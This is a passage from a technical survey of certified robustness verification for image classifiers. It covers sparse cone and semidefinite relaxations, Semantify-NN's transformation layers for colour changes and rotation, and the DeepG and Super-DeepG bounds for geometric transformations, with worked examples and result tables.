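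| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

Without branching, the affine-image version certifies 17 to 57.5 percentage points more images than the best earlier method on each of the five networks, taking 4 to 25 seconds per image. With branch and bound, the gains are 27 to 63.5 points. The Lipschitz product certifies no images on any of the networks.

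On the nine networks from the 2025 study, the new version without branching gains only 2 to 11.5 points over the original. Most of that gain comes from freeing the slopes, because the propagated balls were already nearly tight on these networks.

The improvements are large, but all five networks are small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The experiments on these networks apply the affine-image constraint only to the first layer. The method supports only ReLU networks. Its theory extends to other L_p norms, but the reported tests all use L_2.

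### Cheaper and tighter relatives

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) propose a different compromise between linear and semidefinite programs in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*. They start from the triangle program and add only selected products, at most 32 per hidden layer in their baseline setting. They require 2-by-2 blocks of the matrix, rather than the whole matrix, to be positive semidefinite. For a block with diagonal entries a and b and off-diagonal entry c, this means that a and b are non-negative and c² ≤ ab, a condition that faster second-order cone solvers can handle.

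The tests used only L_infinity balls. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, at radius 0.1, the linear program certified 12.31% of images, the cone program 52.31% and the full semidefinite program 86.15%. The cone program took 0.31 minutes per image and the semidefinite program took 329 minutes. The network was trained with a semidefinite bound, which probably favours the semidefinite verifier.

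A verifier can also run the slow program only on the cases that need it. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, run a linear program first and send only the images it fails to certify to a semidefinite solver. In one MNIST test this cut the running time from 156 to 72 minutes and raised certified accuracy from 22% to 36%, because the semidefinite solver on its own often failed to converge. The cone-program study applies the same idea to each rival class separately, and its fastest variant reaches the full 86.15% in 45 minutes per image.

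In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) seek tighter bounds than the standard semidefinite program gives. They split each neuron into its positive and negative parts, both defined to be non-negative, so the product of any two parts must also be non-negative. The standard relaxation omits these conditions, and adding them gives a "doubly non-negative" program. On small random networks with two inputs restricted to a box, its bounds often matched the exact answer.

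Zhang, Papalia and colleagues replace the full n-by-n matrix with YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. The smaller problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum, and the value it finds is not a sound bound until a separate check confirms that the minimum is global. That check is currently a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the method does not yet scale to networks of practical size.

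## Semantify-NN: colour changes and rotation written as extra layers

The verifiers in the previous sections bound a network's outputs over a ball or a box of inputs, and those inputs don't have to be pixels. In Semantify-NN, Mohapatra and colleagues therefore write an image transformation as one or more extra layers in front of the classifier and give the verifier the transformation's parameters as input.

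### The composition

Fix an image x, and let g_x be the function that takes parameters t = (t1, …, tk) and returns the transformed image, with g_x(0) = x. A parameter might be a rotation angle or a change in brightness. Feeding the transformed image to the classifier f gives the composed function f∘g_x, whose inputs are the k parameters and whose outputs are the class scores. The verifier's question becomes:

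Is the minimum of f_c(g_x(t)) − f_j(g_x(t)), over all t with ‖t‖_p ≤ ε and all rivals j, greater than 0?

This is the same norm-ball question, but the ball contains parameter values instead of pixel changes. Ordinary pixel noise is the special case g_x(t) = x + t, which has one parameter per pixel. When a transformation has only one parameter, the ball is the interval from −ε to ε for every p, so the choice of norm doesn't matter.

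Haze is about the simplest example. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model it by blending each pixel value x with a fixed haze colour C:

(1 − t)x + tC = x + t(C − x)

For a fixed image this is an affine layer with one input, weights C − x and biases x. The blended values never leave the valid range, so the layer needs no clipping. Paterson and colleagues checked such layers with Marabou on networks that read speed-limit signs. For one image, an L_infinity change of 0.002 fooled the first network, while the second required 0.006. However, the first network withstood more haze, up to t = 0.623 compared with 0.525 for the second.

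Some transformations can be checked without a verifier. There are finitely many ways to shift an image by whole pixels or cover part of it with a square patch, so running the network on every case is a proof. Mohapatra and colleagues did this for MNIST in under a second. Rotation angles and colour changes vary continuously, so they can't be checked case by case.

### Where the gain comes from

The small network from the earlier sections, with margin 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), illustrates what a verifier can do with the extra layer. In this example, the transformation sets x1 = x2 = t, for t between −1 and 1, as a brightness change would for a uniform grey image of two pixels.

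The pixel box gives each input its own range, which here is the full square with both inputs between −1 and 1. CROWN's lower bound on that square is −0.5. On the composition, the backward pass continues through one more layer and reaches t. It finds that z1 = x1 + x2 equals 2t and that z2 = x1 − x2 equals 0 for every t. The second ReLU is therefore stable, and only the first needs a chord:

margin ≥ 2.5 − (0.5 · 2t + 1) = 1.5 − t

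The minimum is 0.5, at t = 1, which is the exact answer.

| Method | Pixel box | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, layer by layer | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| CROWN | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Interval propagation gives the same bound with the transformation layer as without it, because it turns the range of t into separate ranges for x1 and x2, which is the pixel box again. This holds for any transformation layer, since separate limits on its outputs can never be tighter than the pixel box. Merging the transformation with the classifier's first layer does improve the interval bound. In the example, the merged layer computes 2t and 0 directly, and the bound rises to 0.5. Merging works only when both layers are affine, with nothing nonlinear between them.

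In this example the property also holds on the whole pixel box, so a stronger verifier could have proved it there. With real images, the box usually contains pictures that the network misclassifies, in which case no verifier can prove the property on the whole box.

### Brightness and contrast

Real pixel values stop at black and white. Mohapatra and colleagues include that limit, with one parameter for contrast (t_c) and one for brightness (t_b):

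new value = min(max(u, 0), 1), where u = (1 + t_c)x + t_b

Two ReLUs reproduce the clipping exactly:

min(max(u, 0), 1) = ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1)

When u is below 0, both terms are 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is active and gives u, and above 1 the difference is u − (u − 1) = 1. For a fixed image, u = x + x·t_c + t_b is affine in the two parameters, so the transformation is one ordinary ReLU layer with two neurons per pixel value. For example, with x = 0.8, t_c = 0.2 and t_b = 0.1, u is 1.06 and the layer returns 1.06 − 0.06 = 1.

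The layer is exact, but CROWN still has to relax its unstable ReLUs, which belong to the pixels that may reach black or white within the parameter range. These can be most of the pixels in an MNIST image, because a background pixel has x = 0. Its u therefore equals t_b, and its first ReLU is unstable whenever the range allows the brightness to both increase and decrease.

A simpler option is to leave out the clipping, as *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) does for a prototype Airbus network. The proofs then also cover images with impossible pixel values, so they remain sound, but the verifier can return counterexamples that no camera would record.

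Elboher and colleagues' brightness layer adds one number b to every pixel. Because this is only addition, the pixels can remain inputs alongside b, so the same layer works for every image and can combine a brightness change with pixel noise. A contrast change multiplies the pixel values by its parameter. To keep the contrast layer affine, they write the image into its weights, so each image needs its own network and the contrast change can't be combined with pixel noise. A verifier that bounds products with planes could handle every image with one network and include pixel noise, but it would need another relaxation.

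### Saturation, lightness and hue

The HSL system describes a colour by its hue (its position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how vivid it is) and its lightness. Changing any of these usually changes a pixel's red, green and blue values by different amounts. For a fixed image, each of these values is a piecewise linear function of the parameter, although the formulas look nonlinear.

Take a pixel with red, green and blue values (0.8, 0.4, 0.2). Its lightness l is halfway between the largest and smallest value, 0.5, and its saturation s is 0.6. At fixed hue and lightness, each channel's distance from l is proportional to the saturation, so a change of t gives

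new R = l + ((R − l)/s) · (ReLU(s + t) − ReLU(s + t − 1))

and likewise for green and blue. The fraction is a constant that depends only on the original pixel. With t = 0.2 the colour becomes (0.9, 0.37, 0.1), and from t = 0.4 onward it stays at (1, 0.33, 0). The formula leaves out grey pixels, whose saturation is 0, so an implementation needs a separate rule for them.

Lightness works similarly but needs two functions of l′ = l + t. One is the clipped value of l′, and the other is a tent that rises from 0 at l′ = 0 to 1 at l′ = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at l′ = 1:

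tent(l′) = ReLU(2l′) − 2·ReLU(2l′ − 1) + ReLU(2l′ − 2)

(The formula printed in the paper gives one minus this tent, apparently a misprint.)

For hue, Mohapatra and colleagues rescale the colour wheel from 360 degrees to the range 0 to 6. As the hue h′ goes once around the wheel, each channel spends a third of the way at its highest value and a third at its lowest, and moves between them in straight lines. The red channel is m + d·φ(h′), where m is the smallest of the pixel's three values, d is the difference between the largest and the smallest, and

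φ(h′) = 1 − ReLU(h′ − 1) + ReLU(h′ − 2) + ReLU(h′ − 4) − ReLU(h′ − 5)

Green and blue follow the same pattern, shifted by two and four units. The example pixel has hue 1/3, and a shift of 1 turns it into (0.6, 0.8, 0.2), a yellowish green. These formulas hold for h′ between 0 and 6, so a pixel whose hue moves outside this range needs further terms.

All pixels share the parameter t but start from different hues, so they reach their bends at different values of t. The pixel box drops the constraint that t is shared, so it includes images in which one pixel has its colour after a shift of +t and its neighbour has its colour after a shift of −t.

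### How far the colour certificates reach

Mohapatra and colleagues compared four ways to find the largest colour change they could certify. The first, naive conversion, computes the most any pixel value can change and uses that as the radius of an L_infinity ball. The second uses the pixel box, and the third uses the transformation layer. The fourth also divides the parameter range into pieces and runs the verifier on each one, which they call explicit splitting.

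The table shows averages over 200 random test images. The CIFAR-10 network has six layers with 2,048 neurons each, and the traffic-sign network has four layers with 256 each. The last column gives the smallest change at which a grid search found a misclassification, so the true limit lies between the last two columns.

| Network and change | Naive ball | Pixel box | Transformation layer | Layer and splitting | Grid attack |
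|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, hue | 0.00316 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation | 0.00167 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| CIFAR-10, lightness | 0.00043 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| Traffic signs, hue | 0.01477 | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |

One unit of hue is 60 degrees on the colour wheel. In the first row, the certified hue shift is 0.2 degrees with the naive ball, 21 degrees with the layer and 58 degrees with splitting, while the attack succeeds at 87 degrees. The layer alone certifies 12 times as much hue change and 47 times as much lightness change as the pixel box.

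Splitting helps because the layer bends in only a few places. The code for *Semantify-NN* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2020) uses pieces of width 0.2 in its hue example. Many pixels do not reach a bend within such a piece, so the layer is exactly affine for them.

For each test image, the certificate excludes only one randomly chosen rival class. The averages would be lower if it had to exclude every rival. Mohapatra and colleagues also did not split the range for the pixel-box baseline, which would have improved it too, so the fairest comparison is between the third and fourth columns of the table.

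### Why rotation is harder

To rotate an image by an angle θ, Mohapatra and colleagues take each output pixel (i, j), find the point in the original image that it comes from, and blend the original pixels around that point. The point has coordinates

i′ = i cos θ − j sin θ, j′ = j cos θ + i sin θ

and the original pixel at (k, l) gets the weight

max(0, 1 − √((k − i′)² + (l − j′)²))

which is 1 minus its distance from the point, or 0 if it is more than one pixel away. The new value is the weighted sum of the original pixels divided by the sum of the weights.

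No finite ReLU layer reproduces this exactly, since it contains sines, cosines, square roots and a division. The one-dimensional case is much easier. In *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Duong, Le and Nguyen verify time-warped audio, where each sample shifts by a fixed offset times one parameter. The weights are max(0, 1 − |k|), where k is the distance along the time axis. Since |k| = ReLU(k) + ReLU(−k), they have an exact ReLU form. Duong and colleagues report that existing verifiers initially solved none of their problems. After the team rewrote the absolute values this way and merged neighbouring affine operations, the verifiers solved 4,289 of 5,508 problems within a minute each.

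The shape of the rotation weights causes more trouble than the square root. For an output pixel ten pixels from the centre, the source point moves along an arc through the original image as θ grows. An original pixel contributes only while the source point is within one pixel of it, which lasts for at most 11.5 degrees of rotation. Over that range, its weight rises from 0 to as much as 1 and falls back to 0.

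A linear upper bound over that whole range must reach the peak, and a linear lower bound must stay at or below 0 at both ends. Together, the two lines do little more than confine the weight to between 0 and 1. They no longer capture how the pixel depends on the angle, so the layer is hardly better than a pixel box. If the range is split at the peak, each half of the curve is nearly straight and two lines can follow it closely.

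So rotation needs splitting much more than colour does. Mohapatra and colleagues found the weights too nonlinear even over 2 degrees, and estimate that good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would take about 40,000 pieces, each with its own run of the verifier. (Two other methods, DeepG and Super-DeepG, instead bound the whole rotation formula with one tight pair of planes.)

### Implicit splitting

Mohapatra and colleagues reduce the number of runs by letting many small pieces share one. They call this implicit splitting:

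1. Divide the range of angles into S sub-ranges, and bound the pixel values separately in each.
2. For every neuron in the next layer, compute its pre-activation limits in each sub-range. Keep the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit.
3. Choose the neuron's two lines from these merged limits. All sub-ranges use the same lines.
4. Repeat up to the output, and take the smallest margin found in any sub-range.

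The matrix products that build the coefficients take up most of the running time, and the verifier now computes them once instead of S times. It repeats only the evaluation of the finished affine bounds, which takes little computation.

Implicit splitting removes most of the error in the transformation layer because the verifier encloses the rotated images in many small sets instead of one large one. The error in the classifier's own ReLUs remains, because their linear bounds must still hold over the merged limits of the whole range. As S grows, the bound approaches the minimum of a single affine function of the pixels over the true curve of rotated images.

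### One pass also certifies the convex hull

Mohapatra and colleagues state a consequence of that remaining error as a theorem. If a linear-bound verifier certifies a set of images in one pass, using one fixed pair of lines per neuron for all of them, it also certifies every weighted average of those images, that is, their convex hull in pixel space.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. The first layer is affine, so the pre-activations of an average of images lie between those of the images. They are therefore within the limits l and u, and the lines drawn for those limits also hold for the average. The limits for the next layer come from affine functions of the pixels. An affine function's value at an average of images is the average of its values at those images, so the average stays within these limits too. Repeating this argument up to the output shows that margin ≥ a·y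 + d for every y in the hull. The right-hand side is positive at each certified image, so it is positive at every average of them.

Since the verifier is sound, it cannot certify a set whose hull contains a misclassified image. For example, a network with one input and margin ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5 has a margin of 0.5 at x = −1 and at x = 1, but −0.5 halfway between them. The verifier can certify the two points in separate passes but not in a single pass. Mohapatra and colleagues give an example in which the average of two images of a 3 looks like an 8. A better classifier is more likely to label that average an 8, which makes a single pass over both images fail.

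For haze, the theorem loses no precision, because the hazy images already form a straight line segment, which is its own convex hull. Clipping and hue changes bend the line in a few places. Rotation curves it along its whole length, so the hull soon contains many overlays of differently rotated images, which no single rotation produces.

Branch and bound avoids the limit by running a new pass in each case. An exact verifier isn't subject to it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that their solver accepts any set of images that is a union of polytopes (convex regions with flat sides). A chain of small polytopes can enclose the exact curve of rotated images, although the curve itself isn't a union of polytopes.

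### How far the rotation certificates reach

Combining the two kinds of splitting makes rotation manageable. For the main results, Mohapatra and colleagues ran one pass per half degree, with 100 implicit sub-ranges in each. The table gives average certified angles in degrees.

| Network | One pass, no splitting | One pass, 10 sub-ranges | Half-degree pieces, 100 sub-ranges each | Grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
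| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.627 | 2.515 | 46.24 | 51.42 |
| MNIST, LeNet (convolutional) | 0.171 | 0.652 | 43.33 | 48.00 |
| Traffic signs, 4 × 256 | 0.041 | 0.206 | 31.53 | 33.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.006 | 0.033 | 14.81 | 37.53 |

Nearly the whole result comes from splitting, and the transformation layer achieves very little on its own. Reaching 46 degrees in half-degree pieces takes more than 90 passes per image. On CIFAR-10, a large gap remains between the certified angle and the angle at which the attack succeeds. The paper includes no pixel-box baseline for rotation, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the layer is better than small pixel boxes with the same amount of splitting.

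A smaller experiment, on ten images and an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, shows how the width of a piece matters:

| Width of each piece | No sub-ranges | 5 sub-ranges | 10 sub-ranges | 20 sub-ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3° | 0.27° | 50.0° | 50.12° | 50.24° |
| 1° | 0° | 30.2° | 40.0° | 50.2° |
| 2° | 0° | 0° | 30.0° | 40.0° |
| 3° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 30.0° |

Wider pieces need more sub-ranges, but beyond some point adding more stops helping. Mohapatra and colleagues suggest that the convex hull is the reason, since a wide piece requires the verifier to certify many images that are not rotations.

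The averages in this table cluster near multiples of 10, as one would expect if each of the ten images either failed almost at once or held up to 100 degrees, the limit set in the code's example command. If so, few images would be close to an average of 46 or 50 degrees. About half would be certified over a very wide range and many of the others hardly at all.

Splitting also means that one failed piece leaves the whole range unproved. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports a splitting experiment without a transformation layer. It divides rotations of up to 40 degrees in either direction into 200 pieces and encloses each in a pixel box. On MNIST, the verifier proved 82.1% of the pieces but the full range for only 15% of the images.

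### Other verifiers behind the same construction

Mohapatra and colleagues write that any L_p-norm verifier can be used with their added layers. Linear-bound verifiers require only that each activation in those layers, continuous or not, has linear bounds. The experiments used two verifiers, CROWN for fully connected networks and CNN-Cert, a 2019 relative of CROWN, for convolutional ones. Both propagate linear bounds, so the experiments did not test semidefinite or exact methods. They also did not test the choice of norm, because hue, saturation, lightness and rotation each have a single parameter, and for brightness and contrast together, the researchers fixed the contrast range and searched for the largest brightness change, which makes the parameter set a rectangle.

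Later work has used this approach with more verifiers, mostly by adding affine or ReLU layers, and the general conditions for doing so depend on the verifier. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included a benchmark with bias fields, which are smooth changes in brightness across an image. A fully connected layer in front of the CIFAR-10 network turned 16 parameters into an image, so the organisers could give the benchmark to every competing tool as a standard L_infinity problem.

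Blur can also be written as an extra layer. Convolving a fixed image with a small grid of weights, called a kernel, is affine in those weights, so they can serve as parameters. In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, Duong, Nguyen and colleagues combined the kernel weights and ordinary pixel noise in a single affine layer, then ran α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Venus on the network with that layer added.

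Their results also depend heavily on the parameter set. To cover motion blur at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees, they let each kernel entry that a blur line might cross vary independently between 0 and 1/5. This box of kernel values has the same weakness as the pixel box, because most of the kernels in it are not motion blur in any direction. The combined set produced counterexamples in 65% to 99% of the problems, depending on the network, compared with 0% to 20% for pixel noise alone. The count includes only counterexamples that still resembled the original image, but some of the increase must come from kernels that no moving camera would produce.

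*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), an industrial study, directly compares two transformations in front of the same classifier, a network that detects new wildfires in infrared images taken from aircraft. The first transformation adds a fire to a background image and makes it up to twice as strong, using one parameter and one affine layer. The property to be verified is that a stronger fire never scores lower than the original one. Running on a single processor, α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 queries, averaging under four minutes each. It proved the property for 1,134 of them and found counterexamples for the other 877, so for 44% of the samples some stronger fire made the network less confident.

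The second transformation models the sensor's blur with four parameters: two for the fire's position within a pixel, one for the width of the blur and one for its intensity. The manufacturer's blur formula contains operations that verifiers do not support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the classifier. With a GPU and four hours per query, α,β-CROWN proved 548 queries, found 212 counterexamples and ran out of time on 1,251. The experiment changes the number of parameters, the layers and the property together, so it cannot separate their effects. The 548 proofs hold for the blur the small network generates. That network's error was below the sensor's noise on a validation set, but Refaeli and colleagues have not yet proved this for every setting of the parameters.

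## DeepG and Super-DeepG: geometric transformations bounded as a single function

Semantify-NN's rotation layer certified very little until its designers split the range of angles into many small pieces. DeepG, introduced by Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, describes the rotated images more tightly. It treats the whole calculation from angle to pixel value as one function and encloses that function between two lines. An ordinary linear-bound verifier then uses these lines to verify the network. Super-DeepG, published in April 2026, computes the same kind of lines much faster on a GPU.

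### Where step-by-step bounds lose precision

A rotated pixel is a blend of the original pixels around its source point, the place it comes from in the original image. With bilinear interpolation, the usual way to blend them, a source point (i′, j′) gives the value

Σ p_kl · max(0, 1 − |k − i′|) · max(0, 1 − |l − j′|)

where p_kl is the original pixel at (k, l). At most four pixels have a positive weight. The weights add up to 1, or less at the edge of the image, so the new value can't exceed the largest of the four.

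Interval arithmetic loses this fact. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 3-by-3 image enlarged or shrunk by up to 2%. Its top left pixel is 0.55, and the three pixels around it are 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49. The corner pixel's weight lies between 0.96 and 1, and the weights of its two direct neighbours can reach 0.02. Interval arithmetic adds the upper limits, 0.55 + 0.01 + 0.01, to get 0.57, which is higher than any of the four pixels. The true range is 0.528 to 0.55, about half as wide as the interval.

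Linear bounds keep the dependence on the angle but lose precision at every operation. Suppose the source point moves diagonally from (0, 0) to (1, 1) as t grows from 0 to 1. The pixel at (1, 0) then has weight t(1 − t), which never exceeds 0.25. A verifier that bounds products with the usual planes treats t and 1 − t as two separate quantities between 0 and 1, so its only upper bounds are t, 1 − t and their weighted averages, all of which average 0.5 over the range. Treating t(1 − t) as a single function allows the constant upper bound 0.25. In a rotation, the errors from bounding each operation separately accumulate over many operations.

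Balunović and colleagues measured the effect. They designed special linear bounds for the additions and multiplications in these formulas, and compared the share of images certified:

| Transformation | Intervals | Linear bounds for each operation | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling by up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shearing by up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

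### Fit a line, then shift it

DeepG first splits the parameter range into pieces. For each piece and each pixel, it finds a lower line in four steps, and an upper line in the same way:

1. Pick some parameter values at random and compute the pixel's exact value at each.
2. Use linear programming to find the line that stays at or below all these samples with the smallest average gap.
3. Bound how far the line rises above the true curve between the samples.
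4. Lower the line by that amount.

The third step makes the result sound. Call the pixel's value minus the line's value the residual r. It is negative wherever the line is too high. If L is a Lipschitz constant for r, then on a stretch of width w with centre c

r ≥ r(c) − Lw/2

DeepG computes this limit for a few stretches, splits the stretch with the lowest limit, and repeats until the lowest limit is within a tolerance ε of a value it has found.

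DeepG obtains L by applying interval arithmetic to the gradient of the pixel formula. These intervals can be loose too, which makes L larger. DeepG then needs more splits and more time, but the final error is still at most ε. The random samples affect how tight the line is, but not whether it is sound. With enough samples, the average gap is, with high probability, within ε of the smallest that any line can achieve.

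### One pixel worked through

Balunović and colleagues follow one pixel of a handwritten digit as the angle φ goes from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees). They sample five angles:

| Angle φ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Line 1.07 − 0.9φ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Residual | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0 |

The linear program returns 1.07 − 0.9φ, which touches the first and last samples. This line isn't yet a sound lower bound, because at φ = 0 it gives 1.07 and no pixel value exceeds 1. With ε = 0.02, the search bounds the largest violation between 0.08 and 0.10. DeepG therefore lowers the line by 0.10, which gives the sound lower bound 0.97 − 0.9φ.

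When the backward pass reaches the image, it replaces each pixel with one of its two lines, just as it does for a ReLU. If this pixel has a coefficient of 2, it contributes 1.94 − 1.8φ to the lower bound on the margin. Every pixel's lines depend on the same φ, so slopes from different pixels can cancel before the verifier takes the minimum over the angle. The bound still misses some of the dependence between pixels, because each pixel can vary between its two lines independently of the others.

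For rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, Balunović and colleagues certified 87.8% of the correctly classified MNIST images with DeepG, compared with 7.1% using intervals. For shifts of up to two pixels both horizontally and vertically, the figures were 77% and 0%. The network's training mattered as much as the bounds. DeepG certified 77% of images against these shifts when the network was trained on both shifted and adversarial examples, but only 12% with ordinary training.

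### Faster bounds and a network trained for them

On a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons, computing DeepG's lines took about 25 seconds per image and the verifier took 528 seconds, so computing the lines added little to the total. With smaller networks and faster verifiers, this step becomes the bottleneck. It is also far too slow for training against the bounds, which requires new bounds for every batch of images.

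Yang and colleagues returned to interval bounds and computed them faster. The interpolation weights depend on the transformation and the image size but not on the image, so their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) computes interval bounds on the weights once and reuses them for a whole batch. It stores only the nonzero weights, typically fewer than 0.5% of the total. FGV computed interval bounds for 256 rotated MNIST images in 0.0029 seconds, compared with 33.1 seconds for Semantify-NN's interval algorithm, which runs on a CPU.

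To compensate for the loose intervals, Yang and colleagues train the network to tolerate them. At each step, they transform an image by a random amount θ. The training loss combines the ordinary loss on the transformed image with the loss on the worst scores that interval propagation allows when the parameter varies slightly around θ. Over many steps, these small intervals cover the whole parameter range.

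On MNIST with rotations of up to 30 degrees, the resulting network reached 94.2% certified accuracy, and verification took 0.00045 seconds per image on an A100 GPU. An adversarially trained network verified with DeepG reached 86%, and verification took 19 seconds per image on the same machine, although DeepG doesn't use the GPU. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, the specially trained network had about the same certified accuracy as the one verified with DeepG (63.2% against 65%) but classified more unrotated images correctly (80.5% against 71.2%). FGV had to split the CIFAR-10 rotation range into 100,000 pieces per image, each 0.0002 degrees wide.

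The method also works for networks that output a number instead of a class. Yang and colleagues trained one to predict a steering angle from a road image. When the image could rotate by up to 2 degrees, the certified range of steering angles was 5.4 degrees wide on average. With ordinary training, the same network had a certified range of 180 degrees, which is too wide to guarantee anything.

### Several lines on each side

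*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents PWL, a method that favours precision over speed. PWL bounds each pixel from below by the maximum of several lines and from above by the minimum of several others. It divides the parameter range into as many parts as there are lines. Each line minimises the gap to the samples in its own part but must be a valid bound at every sample. A Lipschitz search then shifts the whole bound, much as in DeepG.

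A second upper line tightens the bound on the example pixel, whose value barely changes at first and then drops steeply. A single upper line fitted to the five samples is 1.02 − 0.25φ, which gives 0.845 at φ = 0.7, where the pixel is 0.44. With one line for each half of the range, the upper bound before shifting is the smaller of 0.99 − 0.1φ and 1.665 − 1.75φ. This bound is exact at four of the five samples, and the average gap falls from 0.105 to 0.006. A second lower line would not tighten the lower bound, because the samples curve downward and the straight line between the first and last is the best convex lower bound.

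CROWN's backward pass keeps only one line on each side, so Batten and colleagues used VENUS, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, which can include all the lines as constraints. They gave it 30 minutes per query and verified each MNIST image over the full range without splitting it. The table gives the share of 50 images certified for a small convolutional network.

| Transformation | One line on each side | Two lines on each side |
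|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10 degrees | 20% | 48% |
| Shearing, factor 0.2 | 18% | 50% |
| Scaling, factor 1.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Translation, 0.15 | 0% | 32% |

The extra lines matter less when the range is split, because a short piece of the curve is nearly straight. On the MNIST rotation benchmark from the DeepG study, with the range split into ten pieces, Batten and colleagues certified 92.9% of images with two lines and 90.8% with one, compared with DeepG's 87.8%. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark that combines rotation and shearing, the figures were 66%, 65% and 54.2%, in the same order. On both benchmarks, more of the improvement over DeepG came from the setup with VENUS than from the second line. That setup also constrained pixels to their valid range.

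### Super-DeepG: the same lines without a solver

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) keeps DeepG's single pair of lines and replaces its two slow steps with formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once.

The first formula replaces the linear program. The best lower line always touches at least one sample, since a line that touched none could move up and reduce every gap. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample in turn and works out which slopes keep a line through it below all the others. Samples to the right set an upper limit on the slope, and samples to the left set a lower limit. The average gap depends only on the line's height at the mean sampled angle. If the chosen sample lies to the left of the mean, the best slope is the largest one allowed, and if it lies to the right, the smallest. (The formula printed in the paper has these two cases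 the wrong way round.)

In the example, the mean angle is 0.38. The slopes from the sample at 0.1 to the other four are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. The line through this sample with slope −0.9 stays at or below the other four, and it is again 1.07 − 0.9φ. The sample at 0.7 gives the same line. No line through any of the remaining three samples stays at or below all the samples. For instance, a line through the sample at 0.4 would need a slope of at least −0.2 to pass under the samples on its left and at most −1.6 to pass under those on its right.

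With two parameters, such as a horizontal and a vertical shift, the line becomes a plane through three samples. Super-DeepG tries every set of three, so ten samples give 120 candidate planes.

The second formula replaces the repeated splitting. Super-DeepG cuts the range into N equal slices, evaluates the residual at the centre of each, takes the lowest value and subtracts L × width/(2N). This matches DeepG's tolerance if

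N ≥ L × width/(2ε)

If the example residual had L = 2, 40 slices would be enough for ε = 0.02. For MNIST rotations, Cohen and colleagues use L = 29 per radian, the largest value across all pixels in the test images. A one-degree piece then needs about 250 slices for ε = 0.001. A uniform grid usually takes more evaluations than a search that splits only where necessary, but the GPU does them all in one pass. With d parameters, the grid has N^d cells, so the method suits transformations with few parameters.

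Super-DeepG wraps the resulting lines in a custom operation for the auto_LiRPA library. The user adds this operation as the network's first layer and runs CROWN or the faster CROWN-IBP, which computes the hidden neurons' bounds with interval arithmetic. The verifier then works with two affine bounds per pixel instead of the transformation's sines and products.

### Speed, hardware and the width of the pieces

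Cohen and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 images per dataset, using the adversarially trained networks from the DeepG study. The times are per image and cover the whole range. The Super-DeepG times in the second and fifth rows come from runs with the settings in the main comparison, and those in the other rows come from runs with ten samples per line.

| Transformation | Piece width | Certified, DeepG | Time, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Time, Super-DeepG |
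|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 6° | 86% | 48.38 s | 86% | 0.13 s |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 1° | 98% | 210.72 s | 98% | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 65% | 1.90 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 1% | 69% | 248.13 s | 75% | 0.20 s |
| MNIST, shift ±1 pixel | 0.2 pixels | 98% | 460.93 s | 98% | 1.34 s |

Super-DeepG ran on a V100 GPU and DeepG on a 20-core processor, so the speedups reflect both better formulas and faster hardware. DeepG's times also vary a lot between studies. For the CIFAR-10 rotation, Yang and colleagues measured 78 seconds at the same 65%, which would reduce Super-DeepG's advantage from more than 1,000-fold to about 40-fold.

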